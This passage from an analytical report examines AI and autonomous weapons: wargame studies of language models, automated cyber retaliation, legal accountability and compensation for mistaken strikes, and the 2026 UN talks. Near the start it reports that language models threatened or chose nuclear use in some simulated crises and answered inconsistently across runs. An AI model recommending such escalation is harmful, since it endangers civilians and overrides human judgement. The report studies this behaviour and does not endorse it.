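Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler test with many more cases, giving eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised, added alarming sentences to some prompts, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the possible answers were not to escalate, or to threaten or use force, either conventional or nuclear.

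Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threats were more common. The share of answers in which a model either threatened or chose nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. For three models, this share rose by between 4 and 8 percentage points when the prompt described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

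The two experiments give very different rates of nuclear use, partly because Payne's models made many decisions in each game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still far below Payne's figures. His models may also have escalated more because the games had a winner and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

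Neither experiment shows what a model would do in a real warning centre. Payne tested three models in one kind of game, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. For predicted attacks, the most important limit may be that the multiple-choice test didn't let models ask for more information, as an adviser with an uncertain warning usually should.

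### Hitting back through other people's computers

A cyberattack rarely comes directly from the attacker's computer. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked cameras and routers, to overwhelm websites. A state can likewise route an attack through a hospital's server or a firm in a neutral country. Software that strikes back may therefore correctly identify the machine sending the attack and still harm an innocent owner, and more accurate detection doesn't prevent this.

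In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told Wired about a secret program called MonsterMind that could detect attacks and strike back without human involvement. He warned that an attacker could make an attack appear to come from another country, and that the response might then hit a hospital. The government did not confirm his account.

The danger depends on what the software does in response:

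| Response | What the software does | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Refuses traffic from a suspicious machine | Cuts an innocent user off from the defender's network |
| Disabling | Enters or shuts down the machine sending the attack | Stops a hospital or firm from using its own server |
| Retaliating | Damages something the supposed attacker values | Hurts an innocent state and may start a conflict |

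If wrongly blocking a user does a hundredth as much harm as letting an attack through, blocking is justified once the probability of an attack reaches about 1%. The threshold is 50% for disabling a server if a mistake would do as much harm as the attack. An attacker might forge a hospital's address so that the defender blocks the hospital, which could be harmful, but the defender can quickly lift the block.

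Disabling can work well if people prepare it carefully. In 2019 French police took over the server that controlled a malicious program called Retadup and used it to make the program delete itself from about 850,000 computers. But in 2014, when Microsoft took control of internet addresses run by a company called No-IP under a court order to stop criminals who were using some of them, many of the company's legitimate customers also lost service.

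The case for automation is weakest for retaliation. Blocking has to be fast because malicious code works quickly. Retaliating just as fast usually doesn't protect anything, so a state can take days to find out who was responsible.

The exception would be a state that expects to lose the ability to respond. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed a state's leaders or cut the state off from the internet. They think it would appeal to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons, since an enemy could not escape retaliation by striking first. But a lost connection is poor evidence of an attack. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's undersea cable and left most of the country offline for weeks.

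### The law on active cyber defence

The Charter's rules also apply online, but most cyberattacks do too little damage to count as armed attacks. A state can answer a lesser attack with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop. Countermeasures generally have to follow a breach that has already happened, so a prediction is not enough. They also don't justify harming a neutral country whose computers the attacker has used. A state might plead necessity, a narrow exception, if it faced grave and imminent danger and had no other way to protect itself.

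In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime for a company to break into somebody else's computer, even to stop an attack, though the company may block traffic on its own network. The military has more freedom. Section 1642 of the defence act for 2019 allows it to act in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran once US leaders determine that one of those countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of attacks. That section requires an existing campaign, but a separate law gives the military broader authority for cyber operations. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons would not cover software that counterattacks by itself.

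Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets designated police officers and the armed forces enter and neutralize servers, including those abroad, before an attack causes serious harm. The powers were due to take effect in late 2026. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, and officials must consult the foreign minister about servers in other countries. In an emergency, officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. Automated attacks could make such emergencies common, and the commission would then review most operations only after the server had been disabled.

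## Who answers and who pays when the prediction is wrong?

A review may explain a mistaken attack, but it doesn't by itself punish anyone or compensate the victims. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an automated gun guarding a military base. It looks for people who carry weapons, come inside a set perimeter and seem hostile, for example because they ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group approach through the fields, carrying machetes for protection. They keep walking despite the lights and audio warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander approves the shot, while in the other the gun fires by itself.

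The villagers' families could try to hold the commander, the state or the gun's maker responsible. All three usually have a good defence.

### Why an honest mistake usually defeats a war-crimes charge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked that state of mind. A commander who believed the villagers were attackers did not intend to attack civilians. Lawyers dispute whether the mistake must also be reasonable, as *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes.

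The Rendulic rule comes from a case about a mistaken prediction. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had homes across northern Norway destroyed because he expected the Soviet army to pursue him, but it did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge, because it judged his decision by the facts as they had appeared to him.

A German colonel, Georg Klein, benefited from similar reasoning. In September 2009 the Taliban hijacked two fuel tankers near his base at Kunduz in Afghanistan, and he feared they would use the tankers as bombs. An informant said everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. Klein called in American jets, which killed around 100 people, many of them civilians. Prosecutors closed the case because he had believed no civilians were there.

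The families would have a better chance if recklessness were enough, meaning that the commander knew of a serious risk to civilians and took it anyway. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that Article 30 excludes recklessness and that the ICC kept to this strict reading in *Katanga*. But *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several international courts have accepted recklessness, though inconsistently. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) disputes that those rulings establish a general standard.

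Lowering the standard to recklessness might not be enough to convict the gun's operator either. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that people working with autonomous systems would often not count as reckless, because the machine changes what they know. An operator whose display shows "99%" may be unaware of any serious risk, even if most such alarms are false.

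The person who set the threshold has a weaker excuse. In the earlier example, about 100 of the 110 alarms were for harmless objects. If that person knew this and let the weapon fire on every alarm, a prosecutor could argue that they knew innocent people would die, even without knowing which ones. The defence would reply that every shot was aimed at a suspected attacker. International courts do not appear to have settled the point.

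Military superiors can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This rule doesn't help much in assigning responsibility for a wrong prediction, because a gun can't commit a crime and a sentry who made an honest mistake probably hasn't committed one.

If an operator sees the mistake and does nothing, whether that is a crime may depend on how the offence is defined. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a weapon programmed to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for failing to act seems limited to crimes that require a particular result. Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so it may cover an operator who doesn't stop the weapon. The Rome Statute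 punishes the act of directing the attack, so it may not.

### Why victims can rarely enforce a state's responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they disobey orders or no soldier has been convicted. If the state broke the law of war, it owes reparation. Pacholska argues that autonomous weapons change little about this responsibility, because a commander still authorizes their use. If a future weapon could rewrite its own rules, she would treat it like an organ of the state that deployed it.

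Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Some think it does, because the rule forbids attacks on civilians whatever the attacker believed. Others think it doesn't, because "directing" an attack at civilians implies knowing that they are civilians. Pacholska finds modest support for this second view in court rulings and state practice. If that view is right, the state may owe the villagers' families nothing, as long as the base took all feasible precautions.

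Even when families have a strong case, few courts can hear it. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and both states must have accepted its jurisdiction. Courts in the victims' own country must generally grant foreign states immunity for their armed forces' conduct in war. In 2012, the ICJ upheld that immunity even for Nazi Germany's war crimes in Italy.

The remaining option is to sue in the attacking state's courts. Relatives of people killed in the tanker strike tried this in Germany, but the country's highest civil court rejected their claims in 2016, partly because it held that German state-liability law did not cover military operations abroad.

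### *Koohi v. United States*

The USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down. Relatives of some of those killed sued in the United States, accusing the Navy of negligence and the companies behind the ship's Aegis system of defective design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both claims.

The judges thought that courts could hear the case even though it arose from war. They noted that American courts had reviewed military decisions before, and that awarding damages would interfere less with commanders than ordering them to act differently. But nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, with an exception for claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The judges applied the exception although Congress had not declared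 war. They added that the result would have been the same if the Navy had shot down the airliner deliberately.

They gave three reasons for the exception. Liability makes people more careful, and Congress did not want troops "to exercise great caution" when boldness might be needed. War also harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. And few Americans would want to punish their own troops for mistakes made while defending themselves.

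The first reason matters most for firing thresholds. The judges assumed that making the government pay would make crews slower to shoot, and they counted this against liability. Their argument is persuasive for a crew facing real missiles, but more caution would have saved everyone on Flight 655. The second reason could equally support paying more of the victims.

The claim against the companies failed because the judges held that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to people the military directs force against. They applied this rule to the passengers because the aircraft had left an airport shared with the military, was flying near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship.

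### When families can sue the maker

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives American weapons makers another defence. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a maker is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government about dangers it knew of.

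In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court refused to give contractors much broader protection. An employee working under the contractor Fluor had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and an injured soldier sued the company, alleging that it had failed to supervise the bomber. The Court voted six to three to allow the suit because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the alleged failures.

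If an army orders a gun with a 4.8% threshold, and the maker builds it to that specification and warns that it will often shoot harmless people, the maker should be protected. The maker's position would be weaker if overconfident software made the gun fire below the ordered threshold, because the gun would not meet the specification. The maker might also be exposed if the contract only required the gun to stop attackers and left the method to the company. The justices in *Boyle* gave a similar example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the maker.

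*Hencely* may not help the families of Flight 655 or the villagers. The plaintiff was an American soldier, and the case was about supervising an employee, not designing a weapon. The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, so it is unclear how much of that ruling's protection for weapons makers survives. A court might also treat the decision to fire as the military's own, even if the maker's software made it.

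In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which could lead to demands for secret documents and testimony from commanders. A weapons maker would likewise probably blame the threshold the army chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could widen contractors' protection again or narrow it further.

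### What the families of Flight 655 received

Iran first complained to the UN's civil aviation agency. Iran was unhappy with the response and took the United States to the International Court of Justice, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown, so the judges never decided whether the United States had broken the law.

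In the *Settlement Agreement* filed at the International Court of Justice, the United States expressed "deep regret" over the deaths, and both governments agreed that the deal would set no legal precedent. Of the $131.8 million total, only $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records that the other $70 million settled separate claims, mostly about banking.

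Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reported that families would receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. Those figures match the $61.8 million total exactly if 164 victims were wage earners and 84 were not. Iran's news agency reported that another $30 million was for the lost aircraft, but American officials denied this.

The families were paid because Iran took up their case and could sue under a treaty. The villagers in Pacholska's example might have no government willing or able to do that.

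### Condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan

Most families of civilians killed in Iraq and Afghanistan could hope only for a voluntary payment. The US Foreign Claims Act compensates foreigners for some damage American troops cause, such as in road accidents, but not for combat damage. Commanders could instead offer "condolence" or "solatia" payments, which express sympathy without admitting fault.

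The usual maximum payment for a death in Iraq was $2,500, though senior commanders could approve more. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that the Pentagon had spent about $31 million on payments for deaths, injuries and damaged property in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2003 and 2006. After an American aircraft mistakenly attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the US military paid about $6,000 for each death. Germany paid $5,000 to each affected family after the tanker strike.

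A $2,500 payment to a wage earner's family in Iraq would have been less than one hundredth of what the family of a wage earner on Flight 655 received. The two mistakes could be equally innocent or equally careless, but the payments differ largely because of who could bring a claim.

A small payment can still be useful, because a commander can make it within days and the family doesn't need a lawyer. It may also help the army. In *Too Late to Apologize?*, Silverman (2020) found that American payments in Iraq reduced later insurgent violence in the areas where civilians had been harmed.

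The Pentagon's payments for civilian harm remain voluntary. In its defence act for 2020, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on them worldwide, but the Pentagon made none in 2020. It offered payments to the family of Zemari Ahmadi, whom it had mistaken for a bomber and killed in Kabul, after journalists showed that he was an aid worker. Hegseth's later cuts to civilian-protection staff probably make payments less likely, since someone has to establish who died before the Pentagon can pay their relatives.

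Hathaway and Khan show how much depends on the military's own assessment of civilian casualties. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, Central Command counted four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another 60 people as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The unit that had called in the strike also made the first assessment of casualties.

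### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody to fairly blame. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, because the army accepted that risk. Nor are they to blame if the weapon learns from experience, because they can't foresee everything it will do. Blaming the commander is unfair if the commander couldn't predict or control the weapon's choice. Blaming the machine is pointless because it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

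The main objection is that a person still chose to use the weapon. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, argues that existing autonomous weapons are tools, so their operators are better candidates for blame than the machines. It also acknowledges that this can seem unfair when the machine acts unpredictably. But unpredictability can itself be a reason for blame, because a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack risks other people's lives.

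Simpson and Müller raise a different objection to Sparrow's argument. They think a death can be nobody's fault if everyone involved met a fair standard of safety. Ordinary war already has many such deaths. Sparrow's argument therefore seems strongest against weapons that learn in the field, and weak against the Phalanx gun, whose designers and crew know what kind of object it will shoot.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

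The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will find somebody to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions they had little practice in handling.

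A person "on the loop" with 20 seconds to stop a gun is in a similar position. The army can point out that a human was supervising, even if nobody could have supervised well in that time.

Sometimes the operator is at fault. In 2023 an Iranian military court gave its heaviest sentence over Flight 752 to the commander of the missile launcher. By Iran's account, he had fired without permission, so he deserved some of the blame. But many of the victims' relatives thought the trial protected more senior officials, which is close to Elish's concern.

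Her account fits American cases less well. The Navy disciplined nobody on the Vincennes, and investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. After the hospital strike in Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime. Armies seem more inclined to excuse everyone than to blame an operator, at least when the victims are foreign.

### Crootof's war torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes making states, rather than individuals, strictly liable when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of war. Victims would have to show that the attack was unlawful and that the weapon belonged to the state, but not that anyone was careless or meant to do harm. She compares this to the civil liability that exists alongside criminal law in most countries, under which a driver can owe money for an accident without having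 committed a crime.

However, this proposal might give the villagers nothing if an honest mistake doesn't violate the law of war. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm even from lawful attacks, whatever weapon they used. This would cover the villagers and Flight 655, and families would not have to prove what happened inside secret software.

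One objection is that states probably won't accept such a scheme, since they could already pay these victims and mostly choose not to. Another is that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof would keep criminal trials for people who kill deliberately, but a government that can afford the fee may feel little pressure to change.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability will become an obstacle to using AI agents if the organizations responsible for them can't manage or insure against the risk. They are writing mostly about agents in business. For weapons, such an obstacle may be partly a benefit. An army that can't afford to pay for its weapon's mistakes has a good reason not to use it near civilians, but it might also do without an interceptor that would have saved a city.

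### Would paying raise the firing threshold?

In theory it would, because a payment increases the cost of a wrong shot. Suppose, with invented values, that a commander treats a soldier's death as a $10 million loss and a bystander's death as a $500,000 loss. This is the one-twentieth discount from the earlier example, so the threshold starts at about 4.8%. Adding a payment for each bystander killed changes it as follows:

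| Payment for each wrongful death | Threshold | Fires on an alarm that is right 9% of the time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.76% | Yes |
| $2,500 (Iraq) | 4.78% | Yes |
| $300,000 (Flight 655, wage earner) | 7.4% | Yes |
| $500,000 | 9.1% | No |
| $9.5 million | 50% | No |

A condolence payment would make almost no difference, and even one the size of the Flight 655 payment would not stop the weapon from firing. A payment of $9.5 million would make the commander act as if both deaths counted equally. A larger payment would make the commander too cautious, which is the danger the judges in *Koohi* had in mind.

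The calculation also works only if whoever sets the threshold bears the cost. In practice, the payments would usually come from the national treasury. American police forces have the same problem. *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) found that officers personally paid only 0.02% of the money that victims recovered in civil rights cases. A command would be more likely to change its threshold if the payments came out of its own budget.

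There seems to be no study of whether compensation changes how readily armies fire. Evidence on whether liability makes civilians more careful is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose by about 10% where American states reduced drivers' liability for accidents, but other researchers have found no clear effect. After *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices. They may respond by testing their products more carefully, or just by charging the Pentagon more.

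The best military evidence is about prosecution rather than payment. Gaston found that fear of a trial at home made many European soldiers in Afghanistan hold their fire. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan examined the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found the same kinds of error recurring. But in the paper's proposals for reform, which she wrote without Khan, Hathaway argues that prosecuting more individuals will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems. She would put more emphasis on a state's legal duty to correct those systems.

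Making an army pay compensation could give it a reason to find and fix prediction errors, but also a reason to count fewer of the dead as civilians. A compensation scheme would therefore need investigators who don't answer to the unit that fired, and weapons that record what they detected and why they fired.

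## What international limits are proposed, and whom would they protect?

Most proposals for international rules try to prevent mistaken attacks by banning some autonomous weapons or by limiting what others may attack, where, for how long and how often. None of the main proposals sets a minimum level of certainty for firing. A limit can still protect people if it rules out a kind of attack regardless of the software's level of certainty, or if it reduces the number of people a weapon might mistake for a target. Some proposed rules do neither and only specify which officer must authorize the attack.

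We can test each limit on two very different weapons: a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship or a city, and an armed drone that searches a town for enemy fighters and attacks them without human approval.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC (2026) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". This would prohibit the drone, however high its software's confidence, but not the gun. The ban would protect fighters who are trying to surrender and civilians whom the drone might misidentify as fighters. It would also protect enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill.

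It would give less protection to people inside vehicles, because a drone that targets cars, or a gun that misidentifies an airliner as a missile, is arguably not targeting humans directly.

An army could also comply with the ban by having an officer approve each of the drone's targets. If the officer spends 20 seconds on each one, as officers in Gaza reportedly did, the ban might change little beyond adding that approval. Another drawback is that it would forbid a sentry gun in an empty border zone and a small drone that might kill fewer civilians than a bomb. The UN expert group did not include this ban in the report it adopted in September 2026.

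### A ban on unpredictable weapons

A December 2025 draft by the expert group, known as the GGE on LAWS, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The group dropped this ban too. Delegates discussed the group's report the week after its adoption, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil's delegate complained that the group had dropped a ban that came from existing law, and had also removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability.

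The gun would probably pass this test on the open ocean, but near an airport its owners would need much better evidence. The drone would probably fail in a town, because nobody can say in advance who will be in the streets or what they will be carrying. The ban might also have prohibited software like the US Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program, but only if testers had found the problem first.

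However, a predictable weapon can still kill many bystanders. The owner of the weapon with the 4.8% threshold, for example, could have forecast quite accurately how many harmless objects it would fire at. A ban on unpredictable weapons would require an army to find out the error rate, but judging whether that rate was acceptable would require other rules.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues also point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. They add that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do hardly any damage.

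### Limits on target, place, time and number

The December draft also recommended that states limit the types of target a weapon may attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missiles. This would exclude objects that are lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, such as a civilian truck that fighters are using.

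The ICRC's proposed restriction would not affect the gun as long as it fires only at missiles. The ICRC's proposed ban already covers the drone, but a version that hunts vehicles could still attack tanks. It could not attack pickup trucks, so the restriction would protect civilians whose trucks look like those of fighters. The restriction doesn't change how certain the software must be of a match, but a match is more likely to be correct because civilians don't drive tanks.

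The other limits mostly change how many people are exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army sends a group of drones to a town where 1,000 civilians are outdoors and another 500 come out every hour. The software wrongly identifies one civilian in 500 as a fighter.

| Limit | Civilians the drones examine | Civilians attacked by mistake, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole town, ten hours | 6,000 | 12 |
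| Half the town, ten hours | 3,000 | 6 |
| Whole town, one hour | 1,500 | 3 |
| Half the town, one hour | 750 | 1.5 |
| Whole town, ten hours, three attacks at most | Up to 6,000 | No more than 3 |

The software's accuracy and firing threshold are the same in every row. The army can also make the software's alarms more reliable by choosing an area where a larger share of the people are fighters.

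Limits on area and time would place little burden on the gun's crew. They can renew a one-hour permission in seconds, and each renewal gives them a reason to check for civilian aircraft nearby. A limit on the number of attacks could be disastrous, because a gun allowed to fire at only ten missiles would let through the other ten in a 20-missile attack. The crew would need to be able to raise that limit quickly.

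By the expert group's last session, its draft no longer mentioned the number of attacks, and several delegations asked to restore the reference. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of part of that session, includes the ICRC's explanation of the measures still in the draft. These measures set no maximum area or time. Some required only that a user be able to impose a limit, so a drone with an adjustable timer might have complied even if the user always chose the longest setting. After the group adopted its report, the ICRC regretted that the report mostly restated general legal principles and gave weapon designers and users little specific guidance.

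### Control and human judgment

The report requires "control and human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The December draft said "human judgement and control". Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan a mission and decide to switch the weapon on. Bangladesh, commenting on wording that allowed indirect control, worried that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural".

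Under Israel's interpretation, an officer meets the requirement by switching on the gun, or by setting the drone's limits and then releasing it over the town. The rule helps identify someone who must answer for the attack. But it doesn't make the software's predictions more certain or keep anyone out of the drone's path, unless the officer uses that judgment to restrict the drone to a shorter time or a smaller area.

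### The arguments against new limits

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law covers weapons that use AI, and that he had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia also believes that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks by both the gun and the drone, but lawyers still disagree about how much doubt it allows and whether an honest mistake breaks it. The group also could not agree to repeat a rule that Brazil regards as part of existing law, which is odd if that law is enough.

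A statement by Turkey, transcribed by the United Nations on the day the report was adopted, offers one possible reason. Turkey noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want its agreement to the report to imply that every "must" in the text already binds all states. It also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. A "must" that restates existing law for parties to the protocol may therefore create a new obligation for a state that has not joined.

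A second argument is that it is too early to set rules. India wanted more time because the technology is changing quickly, and warned against stigmatizing it. The United States said the group still had to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. Singapore called a binding treaty the "gold standard", but argued that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons didn't join.

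This argument was stronger before September, because states had not yet agreed on a description of the weapons. They now have a working description, and the group's chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, such as all tanks, as opposed to one sent against a particular formation that the attackers have chosen. Fast-changing technology is also a reason to limit the area in which a weapon operates and how long it runs, since those limits make sense whatever software it uses.

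The most persuasive objection concerns defensive weapons. Singapore criticized a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when missiles are seconds away. The ICRC largely agrees. It thinks the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily the weapon itself at every moment.

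Singapore's example is a good reason not to require approval for each shot from the gun. It is a much weaker defense of the drone, because an officer usually has more time to decide about a man walking through a town than about a missile. Jamming is a better argument for the drone, since an officer can't send approval once the radio link is lost, though the drone could still fly home.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

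UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC's summary, quoted by A News, describes the resolution as a call "to negotiate an instrument". If that summary is accurate, the resolution was firmer than the committee's 2025 one, which asked states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Neither phrase specifies what the instrument should prohibit or whether it should be binding.

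The convention's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons, Khaama Press reported. Around 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, LB.ua reported, although it is fighting a war in which drones are very important.

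The conference decides by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties could block the proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News.

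Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The conference placed no new binding limit on either of the two test weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly instead, where no single state can block a vote. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was also negotiated outside the convention, in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons that those countries didn't join would still bind its members, but it wouldn't directly protect people from the largest armies' drones. For a similar reason, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere.

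### Grading weapons by risk

Blanchard and colleagues propose assessing each weapon's risk in its setting before deciding whether to ban, restrict or allow it. Their assessment covers the weapon's hazards, who is exposed, how vulnerable those people are and what safeguards exist. People who can't leave a combat zone, for example because they are disabled or poor, would count as more vulnerable.

They illustrate the idea with a matrix that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A "serious" harm is a negligible risk if its likelihood is below 20%, a high risk between 20% and 60%, and an extreme risk above that. These bands are very wide for weapons. Suppose the drone has a 1% chance of killing a civilian in each attack, and that one such death counts as serious. The risk of a single attack is then negligible. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one civilian death is

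1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and the risk is extreme. The weapon is the same in both cases, so a regulator would first have to decide whether to judge an attack, a mission or a whole war.

The paper presents the matrix only as a starting point, then adjusts it for the quality of the evidence. A likelihood below 20% that rests on weak evidence could count the same as one of 20–40% that rests on strong evidence. A serious harm would then move from negligible to high risk. This addition is valuable because it would give armies a reason to test their weapons and show the results.

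The next step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. For this they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how much satisfying a competing interest, such as national security, matters in that situation. W₁ and W₂ are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle.

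In an invented example, the drone interferes severely with distinction (4) for a moderate military benefit (2), which gives a score of 2 if the weights are equal. The gun interferes slightly (1) for a large benefit (4), which gives 0.25. A state that gives security twice the weight of distinction would reduce the drone's score to 1. As with the firing threshold, the answer depends on how much whoever does the calculation values other people's safety.

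Blanchard and colleagues give no numbers of their own because they might seem arbitrary. They want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organizations to decide what risk is acceptable, though they admit it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. The November conference was a poor model for such a forum, since campaigners complained that states had shut observers out of many discussions. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that overly strict rules could prevent the use of weapons that would have improved compliance with the law.

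### Verification and armed groups

States would also need a way to check whether others obey the rules. An inspector can count guns and drones, but whether a drone waits for an operator's approval depends on software, which an army can change after the inspector leaves. Turkey insisted that the September report should not require states to share source code or training data. The United States suggested voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, which might build some trust, but each state would choose what to reveal.

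Limits on place, time and number are probably the easiest to check. If a drone records its position and the time of each attack, investigators can compare the record with what the army had permitted, and wreckage or video may expose a false record. A ban on targeting people is harder to enforce, because a state can claim that an operator approved the strike. Reliable records would help here too, so the group's decision to remove traceability is a loss. Blanchard and colleagues say monitoring will be necessary whatever level of risk states accept, and doubt that states' existing legal reviews of new weapons are suited to it.

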